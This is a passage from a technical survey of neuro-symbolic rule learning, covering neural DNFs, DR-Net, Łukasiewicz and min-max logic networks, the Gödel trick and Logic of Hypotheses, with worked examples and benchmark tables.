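Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto (October 2026) used this fact to process images in *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters*. A rank filter looks at a small window around each pixel, subtracts an adjustable offset from each value in the window, and outputs the $q$-th smallest result. The minimum, maximum and median are special cases.

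Suppose a window of five pixels gives 6, 3, 7, 5 and 5 after the subtraction, and the filter should output the second smallest value. One can find it by asking, for each grey level, whether at least four of the five values reach that level. At level 5 four of them do, and at level 6 only two do. The highest level that passes is 5, which is the second smallest value. A neuron with five equal weights and $\delta = 1/2$ computes the test at each level. In general, for a window of $n$ pixels, the required setting is

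$$\delta = \frac{n + 1 - 2q}{n - 1}.$$

Marcondes and colleagues replace the tanh by a function that returns only the sign, which makes the result exact.

These networks learn the offsets. The exact derivative works poorly for this because the output comes from one pixel in the window, so the derivative corrects only that pixel's offset. Training therefore computes the output with the exact filter but takes the derivative from a smoothed version of the neuron, which shares the correction among all the pixels.

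They tested the method by training a network of 256 filters to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The network's F1 score on test images was 0.64 when trained with smoothed derivatives and 0.61 with exact ones, compared with 0.58 for the preprocessed images without any learning. With exact derivatives, 75 per cent of the offsets never changed during training, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent with smoothed ones. The experiment supports the neuron as an exact way of counting conditions, but it does not test whether gradient descent can choose the conditions, since the weights are equal and $\delta$ is fixed from the start.

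### Why training starts near a majority vote

Cingillioglu and Russo chose a sum because gradients can become very small in a long product. In a product AND, the derivative with respect to one input contains the factors for all the other inputs, so a few false conditions can reduce it almost to zero. In a sum, a change in $x_i$ changes the total by $w_i$ times as much, whatever the other inputs are. The other inputs affect the gradient only through the slope of the tanh curve, which depends on the total.

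That steepness can vanish too. For example, a neuron for tic-tac-toe might have 27 inputs and weights of size 0.5 with random signs, so that the weighted inputs roughly cancel out. With $\delta = 1$ the bias is −13, where the slope of the tanh is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, no better than for the product neuron whose gates all start at 0.5. With $\delta = 0.1$ the bias is only −1.3 and the slope is 0.26, which is large enough for gradient descent.

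Cingillioglu and Russo therefore begin with a weak bias and strengthen it during training. They start the size of $\delta$ at 0.1 if the inputs are already true or false, and at 0.01 if the network also has to learn its conditions from images. They then multiply it repeatedly by 1.1 until it reaches 1. For an AND neuron with 27 equal weights, this raises the number of conditions that must hold from 15 (just over half) at $\delta = 0.1$ to 21 at $\delta = 0.5$ and all 27 at $\delta = 1$.

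The schedule only postpones the problem of many small weights. Fifty failed conditions with weights of 0.05 reduce the product neuron's output to 0.08, and they also make pix2rule's neuron false. They give $S = 2.5$, so if the largest weight is 1 and $\delta = 1$, the value entering the tanh is $1 - 5 = -4$, and the output is −0.999. The small weights have to shrink before the bias reaches full strength, or the neuron will be false when its rule is true.

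Training sometimes fails at this point. When Cingillioglu and Russo trained on only 100 images, accuracy dipped as the size of $\delta$ approached 1, as if the network almost had to relearn the task. A version for recursive rules failed completely in some runs.

*Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, 2023) reports a worse case, in which the network had to predict 22 kinds of anomaly from the words in space shuttle reports. While the bias was weak, the network's macro-F1 was about 0.45, not far below the 0.545 of an ordinary network. The score fell once $\delta$ passed about 0.5 and never recovered, and the final network scored 0.094. Baugh and colleagues suspect that the data contain few general patterns. They may be right, but the same network scored about 0.45 before the bias forced it to behave logically.

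A more straightforward advantage is that the network can handle negation without a second copy of each input. A negative weight times a false input, −1, gives a positive number, so a satisfied negation counts in the rule's favour. Perreault and colleagues later removed the need for second copies in product neurons too. Pedrycz's warning about the −1-to-1 scale doesn't apply to the weighted sum, which never multiplies one input by another.

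### The neural DNF

A layer of these neurons with $\delta = 1$, followed by a layer with $\delta = -1$, has the structure of a DNF formula, and Cingillioglu and Russo call it a neural DNF. After training, they set each weight to zero if the network performs almost as well without it. They then try a range of thresholds, setting each weight whose magnitude is above the threshold to 6 or −6 according to its sign and the rest to zero, and finish by pruning again. The remaining weights of each AND neuron give the conditions of one rule.

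They tested it in 2021 on a problem about graphs, which are networks of labelled points and links. The learner sees graphs marked true or false and must work out which hidden patterns make a graph true. The rules were long, averaging about 7 conditions in the easy version, 37 in the medium one and 51 in the hard one. The soft network's median run classified all the test graphs correctly at every level, and the extracted rules were right on at least 99 per cent. Training took a little over two minutes. FastLAS, a program that searches for rules symbolically, solved the easy version in 30 seconds but had not finished the medium one after 16 hours.

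Extraction sometimes improved accuracy. When the researchers flipped 15 per cent of the facts in the easy training data, the soft network's accuracy fell to 0.89, but the extracted rules still scored 1.00. They attribute this to the pruning, which compares networks on noise-free examples and so removes wrong weights. With 30 per cent flipped in the hard version, however, extraction lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.74. On images, where the network had to learn the conditions as well as the rules, the extracted rules consistently did better than guessing only if the soft network was at least 99 per cent accurate.

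### Making classes and actions exclude each other

In a neural DNF with several outputs, each output has its own rules, so two outputs can be true at once. This is a problem if an example can belong to only one class. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for such tasks, does not solve it. A softmax turns the outputs into shares, and the loss is low whenever the correct class has by far the largest share. Baugh and colleagues give the example of three outputs of −2, 1.5 and 3 before the tanh. The third class receives a share of 0.81, so the loss is low if that class is correct, but the second and third outputs are both positive, so both classes count as true.

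Their neural DNF-EO, for "exactly one", adds a final layer to the neural DNF during training. The layer has one AND neuron for each class, with a fixed weight of −6 on every *other* class, so each neuron computes "none of the other classes is true". If the neural DNF makes exactly one class true, only that class is true in the final output. If it makes two true, each neuron has at least one true class among its inputs, and every output is false. The network can therefore reach a low loss only if the neural DNF makes exactly one class true. After training, the researchers remove the extra layer and extract rules from the remaining network.

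The researchers used it to identify birds from attributes such as the colour of the bill. The soft network was perfect for any number of species up to 200, with exactly one species true each time. The extracted rules were perfect for up to 20 species, but their Jaccard index fell to 0.225 for 200. (This index scores a prediction of two species, one of them right, as a half.) The perfect scores mean little, since the researchers had removed noise by giving all birds of a species the same attributes, and an ordinary network and a decision tree also made no errors. The fall to 0.225 is more informative, because it shows that rounding the weights leaves many overlaps among 200 sets of rules that must never overlap.

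An agent that learns by trial and error needs something further, because it may have to choose its actions at random with certain probabilities. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, replace the tanh on the output layer by

$$\tilde{y}_k = 2\,\text{softmax}(d)_k - 1,$$

where $d$ contains the outputs of the OR neurons before any tanh. Each $\tilde{y}_k$ lies between −1 and 1 like any other truth degree, and rescaling it to the 0-to-1 scale gives back the softmax, so the actions have probabilities that add up to 1. An additional loss term pulls the ordinary tanh outputs towards the same probabilities. If training makes one action almost certain, that action's tanh output becomes positive and the others negative, and the rules select one action.

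In one test the agent had to turn right in a small grid, then open three doors and walk through them. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced a network that reached the end, and 25 of those yielded rules that did so in the fewest possible steps. In the other successful run, one output neuron had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on its three rules. Setting all three to 6 made the weaker rules as important as the strongest one, and two actions came out true at once.

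Weights of 6, −6 and 0 correspond exactly to rules, so rules can also be turned back into a network. The researchers changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal square instead of entering it. They then edited the rules by hand and converted them into a network, which solved the new task without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the old task failed.

### Exact conjunctions from unequal weights

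Pix2rule's neuron tolerates failed conditions up to half its largest weight. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, remove the tolerance. The AND neurons of their DR-Net take inputs of 0 or 1 and compute

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i - \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i + 1.$$

If every condition holds, the positive weights cancel out and $y = 1$. Each failed condition lowers $y$ by the absolute value of its weight, so $y = 1 - S$, where $S$ is the sum of these reductions. The neuron outputs 1 if $y$ is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. Any non-zero weight counts as a full condition, so a neuron with weights of 3, 1 and 1 is an ordinary AND of three conditions. The OR neuron adds the outputs of the rules it has selected and subtracts a half.

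This makes the rules exact throughout training, but a condition leaves a rule only when its weight is exactly zero, which ordinary gradient descent rarely achieves. Qiao and colleagues therefore attach an on-off switch to each weight, learn the probability that it is on, and penalize the expected number of rules and conditions. The all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient, so they use the straight-through estimator. They also found it more effective to train the two layers in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns.

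In 2021 tests, DR-Net was slightly more accurate than the other rule learners. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, it scored 84.4 per cent, against 83.7 for the best of the others and 87.1 for an uninterpretable deep network. DR-Net used 109 rules and conditions in total on that dataset, whereas one competitor reached 81.4 per cent with only 40. On a credit-risk dataset, its lead over the nearest competitor was 0.04 percentage points, far smaller than the standard error of about one point.

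### Constrained Łukasiewicz neurons

DR-Net's sum is closely related to Łukasiewicz's AND, which also adds up how far each input falls short of 1. Riegel and colleagues keep the truth degrees that DR-Net rounds away. For inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of zero or more, their neurons are

$$
\text{AND}(x) = f\Bigl(\beta - \sum_i w_i(1-x_i)\Bigr), \qquad \text{OR}(x) = f\Bigl(1 - \beta + \sum_i w_i x_i\Bigr),
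$$

where $f$ can be the function that replaces negative values by 0 and values above 1 by 1. If $\beta$ and all the weights are 1, these are Łukasiewicz's operations. A larger weight makes a shortfall in that input more costly.

Here $\beta$ is a separate parameter again, so the neuron needs constraints to remain a logical gate. Riegel and colleagues choose a threshold $\alpha$ above one half, and count a truth degree above $\alpha$ as true and one below $1-\alpha$ as false. An AND should then give at least $\alpha$ when all its inputs are at least $\alpha$, and at most $1-\alpha$ when any input is that low, even if the others are 1. For the formula above, this means

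$$\beta - (1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i \ge \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta - \alpha w_i \le 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Both can hold for $n$ conditions only if $\alpha$ is greater than $n/(n+1)$. A threshold of 0.9, for example, allows at most eight conditions. With nine or more, small shortfalls could add up to as much as one complete failure, so no choice of weights can separate the two cases.

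Logical Neural Networks also have a different purpose from the neural DNF. The user supplies formulas, and the network has one neuron for each AND, OR, implication or negation in them. Each neuron keeps a lower and an upper bound on its truth degree, so it can represent "unknown" as the range from 0 to 1. Inference also runs backwards: if "x or y" is true and x is false, the network raises the lower bound on y. The loss function includes contradictions, where a lower bound exceeds the upper one. Cingillioglu and Russo say their own layer has the advantage of needing neither a given set of formulas nor constraints on the weights.

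### Integer weights

One can avoid weighted conjunctions by allowing only the weights −1, 0 and 1. Consider a neuron with $p$ weights of 1 and $n$ weights of −1, whose output is the sum cut off at 0 and 1. For all truth degrees between 0 and 1, it computes exactly Łukasiewicz's AND of its conditions if its bias is $1-p$, and their OR if its bias is $n$. The AND needs a bias of $1-p$ because Łukasiewicz's AND of $p+n$ conditions is their sum minus $p+n-1$, cut off at 0. Each negated condition is $1-x$, so the $n$ negations add $n$ to the constant, which leaves $1-p$. DR-Net has the same bias when all its weights are 1 or −1.

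Other integer biases give other functions. With three weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the neuron computes "at least two of the three" on true-or-false inputs, which is neither an AND nor an OR. It still has an exact formula in Łukasiewicz logic. By McNaughton's theorem, so does every continuous function from truth degrees to truth degrees that consists of linear pieces with integer coefficients. This includes any neuron with integer weights and bias whose output is cut off at 0 and 1. Without the cut-off, there may be no such formula. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) proves, for example, that no Łukasiewicz formula is equivalent to the plain sum $x + y$.

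The difficulty is to arrive at integers by training. In September 2026, Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, compared three methods:

- The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm uses information about curvature to take large, accurate steps in small networks. It ends at integers only if a good solution happens to lie close to them.
- The straight-through method computes the output with rounded weights, turning sizes above one third into 1 or −1 and the rest into 0, and applies the corrections to continuous copies of the weights.
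- The penalty method trains normally for 65 per cent of the time, then adds $w^2(1-w^2)$ to the loss for each weight, which is zero only at −1, 0 and 1, together with a penalty on the size of the weights.

In the first method, Leandro uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The neuron that combines the two always has exactly two inputs, each with weight 1. A bias of −1 makes it an AND, a bias of 0 makes it an OR, and any other integer makes its output constant, so it is readable whatever the layer has learned. The neurons in the layer itself are not guaranteed to be readable. If one of them is not a plain AND or OR, Leandro's procedure splits it into neurons with two inputs and keeps the closest match. For "at least two of the three", one such split is "(first or second) and third", which is wrong when only the first two are true. The extracted formula may therefore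 be an approximation even though an exact one exists.

Leandro ran each method ten times on six standard datasets. The straight-through and penalty methods reached integer weights every time.

| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt: mean accuracy | Levenberg–Marquardt: runs reaching integers | Straight-through: mean accuracy | Penalty: mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8 | 6 of 10 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
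| Heart disease | 57.0 | 9 of 10 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5 | 7 of 10 | 60.0 | 55.8 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1 | 7 of 10 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4 | 10 of 10 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2 (soft network) | 0 of 10 | 57.2 | 63.2 |

Residual connections helped the first method on the heart disease data, where it never reached integers without them. But accuracy was low, and none of the three methods did better on average than a program that always answers "healthy", which would be right 60.7 per cent of the time because 37 of the 61 people in the test set were healthy. On five of the six datasets, the penalty method gave exactly the same accuracy in all ten runs because it had deleted the useful weights and left a network with a constant output.

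The best single result comes from MONK-3, a problem about imaginary robots. After six steps, one run of the Levenberg–Marquardt method reached the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", in which each name stands for one particular value, and classified 97.2 per cent of the test cases correctly. Leandro attributes the other 2.8 per cent to wrong labels, but a missing rule is a more likely explanation. In MONK-3, a robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. The formula omits the second condition, and 12 of the 432 test cases (2.8 per cent) satisfy only that condition.

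Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that the penalty method found. It uses five of the 22 inputs, including the number of narrowed blood vessels and the maximum heart rate, and has a reported accuracy of 85.0 per cent. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the table, in which all ten runs of the penalty method on that dataset scored 60.0 per cent.

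## The view that only minimum and maximum survive rounding

A network with discrete weights can still give different results from the rules it encodes, because its truth degrees need rounding too. Two inputs of 0.6 both round to true, but their product, 0.36, and their Łukasiewicz AND, 0.2, round to false. Two inputs of 0.4 both round to false, but their product OR, 0.64, rounds to true. The minimum of the first pair, 0.6, and the maximum of the second, 0.4, round correctly. Daniele and van Krieken prove that every formula made of minimum, maximum and negation rounds correctly, however many layers it has.

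### Why the signs always agree

Their proof uses the scale on which positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false. *Noise to the Rescue* (Daniele and van Krieken, 2025), an earlier version of the work, shows that this scale is equivalent to the usual one from 0 to 1. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the numbers to degrees between 0 and 1 without changing their order, and it maps positive numbers to degrees above 0.5. Because $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, changing a number's sign corresponds to the usual negation.

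Write $s(x)$ for the sign of $x$, which is 1 or −1. The proof needs three facts:

$$
s(-x) = -s(x), \qquad s(\min(x,y)) = \min(s(x),s(y)), \qquad s(\max(x,y)) = \max(s(x),s(y)).
$$

The first is obvious if $x$ is not zero. The second holds because a minimum is negative exactly when at least one of its inputs is, and the third because a maximum is positive exactly when at least one of its inputs is. On the values −1 and 1, minimum and maximum are the ordinary AND and OR. We can therefore move the rounding past each operation in turn, from a formula's output back to its inputs, without changing the answer.

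If A = −2.3, B = 3.1 and C = 1.5 in the formula "(A or B) and not C", the maximum of A and B is 3.1 and "not C" is −1.5. The minimum of those two is −1.5, which rounds to false. Rounding A, B and C first gives "(false or true) and not true", which is also false.

Among the three standard versions of fuzzy logic, only Gödel's has this property, but some less familiar versions also have it. For example, an AND that equals $0.5 + 2(a-0.5)(b-0.5)$ when both inputs are at least 0.5, and the minimum otherwise, is a valid t-norm. It gives 0.52 for two inputs of 0.6, and it always rounds correctly at 0.5. Only the minimum rounds correctly at every threshold, because an AND that exceeds $t$ exactly when both inputs do, for every $t$, must equal the smaller input.

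### Only one path carries the gradient

Minimum and maximum have a drawback in training. A small change in the larger of two numbers does not change their minimum, so the minimum has a derivative of 1 with respect to its smallest input and 0 with respect to the others. The maximum likewise has a non-zero derivative only for its largest input. The non-zero derivatives therefore form a single path from the output back to one variable.

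In the example, the path runs through "not C" to C, and A and B receive no gradient. If we want to make the formula true and use steps of 0.4, C falls from 1.5 to 1.1, 0.7, 0.3 and finally −0.1, which makes "not C" true and therefore the formula too.

Daniele and van Krieken show that the direction of such a step depends only on signs. If the formula is false, gradient ascent moves the variable at the end of the path towards zero, and eventually past it. If the formula is true, gradient ascent moves the variable away from zero, so further training cannot undo a solution.

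Gradient ascent on minimum and maximum works much like some older programs that search for solutions to logical formulas. These programs usually work on an AND of ORs, called conjunctive normal form (CNF), in which each OR is a clause. A local search program such as GSAT starts with random true-or-false values and flips one variable at a time. In gradient ascent, when the whole formula is false, the minimum is the value of some false clause, the maximum inside that clause selects one variable, and repeated steps flip it. The two methods differ mainly in how they choose the variable, since gradient ascent uses the sizes of the continuous values.

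It can also get stuck, which is the main weakness of local search. "(A or B) and not B" has one solution, with A true and B false. If A starts at −3 and B at −1, the false part is "A or B", and the gradient raises B because it is larger than A. With steps of 0.4, B goes from −1 to −0.6, −0.2 and 0.2. Now "not B" is the false part, so the gradient lowers B again. B then alternates between −0.2 and 0.2 forever, and A, which has to become true, never changes.

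This problem is less severe when a network learns rules from data. The gradient for each training example follows its own path, so a batch of examples can change many weights, although each example still changes very few.

### The Gödel trick

As a remedy, Daniele and van Krieken propose adding fresh random noise to every variable at every step, computing the formula from the noisy values, and applying the gradient to the values without noise. They call this the Gödel trick.

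In the example above, noise sometimes raises A above B for one step, and A then receives the gradient. If A is at −3, B is at 0 and the noise follows the standard logistic distribution, this happens on about 9 per cent of steps. The formula does not contain the negation of A, so A only moves up and eventually becomes true.

Logistic noise also gives the numbers a probabilistic meaning, because a variable at $x$ comes out positive with probability $\sigma(x)$. At each step, the noise therefore gives every variable an independent true-or-false value, and the formula comes out positive exactly when those values satisfy it. Over many steps, the share of positive results estimates the probability that the formula is true.

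Product logic gives "a and not a" a truth degree above 0 whenever a is uncertain, whereas the noisy minimum is always negative. Daniele and van Krieken acknowledge one gap in their argument, which is that the method estimates the probability but its gradient does not estimate the probability's gradient.

Some variables come in groups of which exactly one must be true, such as the nine digits that a Sudoku square can hold. For these groups, the method subtracts the mean of the two largest noisy values from every value in the group. Suppose three options have values 2, 1 and 0, which become 1.7, 2.1 and 0.2 after noise is added. The mean of the two largest is 1.9, so the shifted values are −0.2, 0.2 and −1.7. Unless the two largest values tie, the largest is always positive after the shift and the others never are.

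If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, the result is the same as the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way to sample from a softmax. The trick adds Gumbel noise to each score before the softmax and picks the option with the largest total, which selects each option with its softmax probability. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shift does not change which option is largest, and the sign marks that option as true and the others as false. Logistic noise on a single variable is the two-option case, because the difference between two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution.

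### Satisfiability and Sudoku

Satisfiability problems test only the search, because they have no examples or labels, and the task is just to find values that make a formula true. Daniele and van Krieken used problems with known solutions from SATLIB, a public collection. They tuned every method on the smallest problems, which have 20 variables and 91 clauses, and dropped Łukasiewicz's logic after it solved none of them. The table gives the percentage of problems that each method solved at least once in 100 runs.

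| Problems | Product | Gödel, no noise | Gödel trick, logistic noise | Gödel trick, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 variables | 48.1 | 94.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Random, 250 variables | 0 | 0 | 40 | 99 |
| Graph colouring, 30 points | 0 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 200 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Planning with stacked blocks | 0 | 0 | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| Quasigroups | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
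| Bounded model checking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the smallest problems, only 7.6 per cent of the runs without noise succeeded, against 23.8 per cent for the product, but the noiseless method solved nearly every problem at least once, so restarting from another point was often enough. At 250 variables, restarts no longer helped, but adding noise did. Uniform noise usually worked better than logistic noise, perhaps because logistic noise is more often close to zero and so leads to less exploration.

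This is good evidence that noise gets the search unstuck, but the comparison includes only other fuzzy logics, not a dedicated solver. Daniele and van Krieken acknowledge that their method can still get stuck in cycles and lacks the global deduction of modern solvers.

In their other experiment, Visual Sudoku, Daniele and van Krieken trained a system to decide whether a complete 9 × 9 board of handwritten digits is valid, without labels for the individual digits. A convolutional network, a standard kind of network for images, reads each digit, and the logical part checks that no two squares in the same row, column or block hold the same digit. This check requires 7,290 clauses, and the minimum would pass the gradient to only one of them. They therefore trained each clause separately at first and later joined them by a minimum.

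The Gödel trick reached 62.95 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.25 per cent for A-NeSI, which uses neural networks to approximate probabilistic reasoning, and 51.2 per cent for a convolutional network without logic. The Gödel trick took 8.5 minutes and A-NeSI took 20.3 minutes. These accuracies are better than they look, because a network that reads 99.4 per cent of digits correctly gets all 81 right only 61 per cent of the time.

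Gödel logic without noise scored 61.19 per cent here, which is within the spread between runs. So the noise, which was decisive on large satisfiability problems, did little for accuracy on this task. Training the clauses separately may already have removed most of the difficulty.

### A choice between formulas

The rules of Sudoku are known, and only reading the digits needed training. *Logic of Hypotheses*, by Bizzaro and Daniele, extends the method to learning the rules themselves. It adds one symbol to ordinary logic, a pair of square brackets around a list of formulas, and training has to choose one formula from the list. For example, "[a, b] and [c, d] and not e" stands for four ordinary formulas, one for each way of making the two choices.

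To make a choice trainable, they give each option $\Phi_i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and replace the brackets by either of these expressions:

$$
\max_i\, \min(w_i, \Phi_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_i\, \max(1 - w_i, \Phi_i).
$$

The expression on the left means "some option is both chosen and true", and the one on the right means "every option is either not chosen or true". If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, both expressions equal the truth value of the chosen option.

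During training, the weights lie between 0 and 1. Each option has a trainable number $z_i$. To compute the weights, the program adds Gumbel noise to these numbers, subtracts the mean of the two largest from all of them, divides by a constant called the temperature, and applies the sigmoid. The subtraction, which comes from the Gödel trick, leaves only the largest number positive, so exactly one weight exceeds 0.5. After training, the program adds no noise.

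Suppose the formula is $X_1 \wedge [X_2, X_4, X_5]$, the three numbers are 0.9, −1.0 and 0.3, and for simplicity there is no noise and the temperature is 1. The mean of the two largest is 0.6, so the shifted numbers are 0.3, −1.6 and −0.3, and the weights are 0.57, 0.17 and 0.43. The current rule is therefore $X_1 \wedge X_2$. Now take an example that has an X on squares 1, 4 and 5 but not on square 2, and whose label is "true". The expression on the right above gives

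$$
\min\bigl(1,\ \max(0.43,\,0),\ \max(0.83,\,1),\ \max(0.57,\,1)\bigr) = 0.43,
$$

which rounds to false, as the rule does. The gradient goes to the weight of $X_2$. This weight depends on the difference between the two largest numbers, so training lowers the number for $X_2$ and raises the one for $X_5$ by the same amount. They meet at 0.6. Beyond that point the rule is $X_1 \wedge X_5$, and the output is above 0.5. The rule and the network change their answer at the same moment. ($X_4$ would have fitted this example equally well, but its number never moved.)

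With product logic, rounding the output can give a different result from rounding the weights and inputs first. Bizzaro and Daniele give the example of a choice between a and b with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, where a has a truth degree of 0.7 and b has a truth degree of 0. Rounding the weights selects a, and its truth degree rounds to true. The product version outputs $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, which rounds to false, while the min-max version outputs 0.6, which rounds to true.

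The gated neurons of Payani and Fekri are a special case. An AND neuron that can include or leave out each input is a conjunction of choices of the form $[x_i, \text{true}]$. Each choice becomes the factor $1 - m_i(1 - x_i)$ with product operations, and $\max(1 - m_i, x_i)$ with minimum and maximum. Using minimum and maximum removes the problem of many small weights. The fifty false inputs with gate weights of 0.05, which bring a product neuron down to 0.08, reduce the minimum only to 0.95, the same as one such input would.

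Bizzaro and Daniele write that they know of no other rule learner of this kind whose rules can be extracted without loss at any point in training. DR-Net comes close, but it depends on the straight-through estimator, whereas a min-max network uses its actual derivative.

The two expressions for a choice do differ in training. Inside a conjunction, the right-hand expression leaves the weight of an already true option unchanged, but the left-hand one can raise or lower it even though the example contains no evidence either way. In tests with random rules over ten variables, Bizzaro and Daniele got higher F1 scores and faster training when they used the right-hand expression inside conjunctions and the left-hand one inside disjunctions.

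### Rules that are partly known

Brackets also let a user fix the parts of a formula that are already known. Bizzaro and Daniele tested this on an invented wildfire task with 2,048 examples. Each has a computer-drawn aerial image and seven recorded facts, such as low humidity or lightning. The true rule requires fuel, dryness and a trigger, each with a short definition. A convolutional network had to learn to recognise forest and dry vegetation from the final label alone.

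Bizzaro and Daniele compared four amounts of prior knowledge. The user supplied the whole rule, only the definition of fuel, three lists of candidates with one correct definition in each, or a single pool of the 3 correct definitions and 12 wrong ones. More knowledge gave better results. In the settings where some of the logic had to be learned, the network also did better than ∂ILP, the earlier rule learner by Evans and Grefenstette. The comparison is imperfect because ∂ILP could not express these settings, so Bizzaro and Daniele had to modify it.

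Restricting a network to fewer formulas does not always make learning easier. In another test, the true formula was an AND of five clauses over ten variables, and each clause had three conditions, exactly one of which was not negated. A network restricted to clauses with one un-negated condition learned slightly better than one that allowed any clause. Also fixing the length at three conditions left the fewest formulas to search, but gave the worst results of all. The researchers suggest that choosing among ten variables ties their weights together, whereas separate on-off choices can change independently. Payani and Fekri had similar trouble when they tried to pick conditions with a softmax.

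### Twelve tables of data

In a test without prior knowledge, Bizzaro and Daniele used 12 datasets from the UCI repository, with all measurements already converted into true-or-false statements. They gave each method 80 trials to tune its settings, then trained it ten times and measured macro-F1 on the held-out 20 per cent of the data. The competitors included Wang and colleagues' product network, the Multilayer Logical Perceptron (MLLP), and the rules extracted from it. The table shows the seven datasets on which these methods differ most.

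| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary network | MLLP, soft | Rules from MLLP | Logic of Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Blogger | 2 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Connect-4 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chess endgames | 18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
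| Letter recognition | 26 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Mean of all 12 | | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

On the other five datasets, all four methods score at least 0.96. The fair comparison for Logic of Hypotheses is with the rules from MLLP, since users can read the rules from both, and the two differ by only 0.01 overall. The rules from Logic of Hypotheses are better on five datasets, equal on four and worse on three. Two of the losses are on chess and letter recognition, which have by far the most classes. Bizzaro and Daniele suspect that the cause is their method for making the classes mutually exclusive, which applies the same shift to the final outputs. Without these two datasets, the means are 0.87 for Logic of Hypotheses, 0.86 for the rules from MLLP and 0.89 for the ordinary network.

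Some of the wins are uncertain too. The blogger dataset has only 100 examples, so the test set has 20, and the score varied by 0.08 between runs. On Connect-4, both logical methods score far below the ordinary network. Rounding cannot be the reason, because the soft MLLP scores no better than the rules obtained by rounding it.

The rounding theorem ensures that the rules are faithful but doesn't affect their length. On the seven datasets with two classes, Bizzaro and Daniele restricted Logic of Hypotheses and MLLP to an OR of ANDs and counted the rules. Logic of Hypotheses produced far fewer on bank marketing (14 on average, against 119) and on the telescope data (31 against 74), but more on the other five. On ordinary tic-tac-toe, MLLP produced eight rules of three conditions each, and Logic of Hypotheses produced 12 rules averaging 3.5 conditions.

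### Tic-tac-toe from pictures

The largest differences appeared when the conditions had to come from images. Bizzaro and Daniele replaced each X on the tic-tac-toe boards with a picture of a handwritten 0, each O with a 1 and each blank with a 2. A convolutional network turned every picture into three numbers between 0 and 1, which served as the conditions for the logical part. The network had not been trained to recognise digits, and the only label was whether X had won. After training, the researchers named each of the three outputs after the digits that activated it. They could then test the extracted formula on boards with the correct symbols, so misread pictures did not affect its score.

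The scores are macro-F1 averaged over 30 runs. MLLP and Logic of Hypotheses each have one version that learns an OR of ANDs (DNF) and one that learns an AND of ORs (CNF).

| Method | Soft network, on pictures | After rounding, on pictures | Extracted formula, on correct symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.91 | – | – |
| Logic gate network | 0.96 | – | 0.37 |
| MLLP, DNF | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
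| MLLP, CNF | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Logic of Hypotheses, DNF | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Logic of Hypotheses, CNF | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Rounding does not change the scores of Logic of Hypotheses, as the theorem requires, and using the correct symbols then raises them. MLLP scores slightly lower after rounding. Its DNF version has a low average mainly because 4 of the 30 runs got stuck always giving the more common answer, as did 2 runs of the ordinary network.

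The logic gate network, in which each neuron learns a two-input operation, drops from 0.96 to 0.37, slightly below the 0.39 scored by always answering "X won". Not every run failed, since the best still reached 0.885. The gates may not account for the whole drop, because the extraction also replaces the image network's intermediate values with definite symbols. A soft network can come to depend on those values, unlike a min-max network, whose true-or-false answers, at least, cannot depend on them.

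Some high-scoring formulas were long. The best DNF formula from MLLP scored 0.991 but had more than twenty rules, made up entirely of conditions such as "square 1 does not hold an O". The best CNF formula from Logic of Hypotheses scored 0.999 and was about as long. The DNF version of Logic of Hypotheses found the eight winning lines exactly in only 4 of its 30 runs.

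## The view that the network should learn which operation each neuron performs

Apart from Hirota and Pedrycz's compound unit, the designs above fix in advance which neurons are ANDs and which are ORs, but a network can also learn this. A function of two true-or-false inputs gives a true-or-false output for each of four input pairs, so there are $2^4 = 16$ such functions. They include AND, OR, exclusive or (XOR, true when exactly one input is true), "a implies b", the negations of these, and trivial cases such as "a" and "always true". In the networks of *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, every neuron has two inputs and learns which of the 16 functions to compute. The program picks each neuron's inputs at random before training and never changes them.

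Each function first needs a version for truth degrees. The product operations supply one: XOR, for example, becomes $a + b - 2ab$, and "a implies b" becomes $1 - a + ab$. Each neuron then has 16 trainable numbers, which a softmax turns into shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$. The neuron's output is the average of all 16 functions, weighted by their shares:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i\, g_i(a, b).$$

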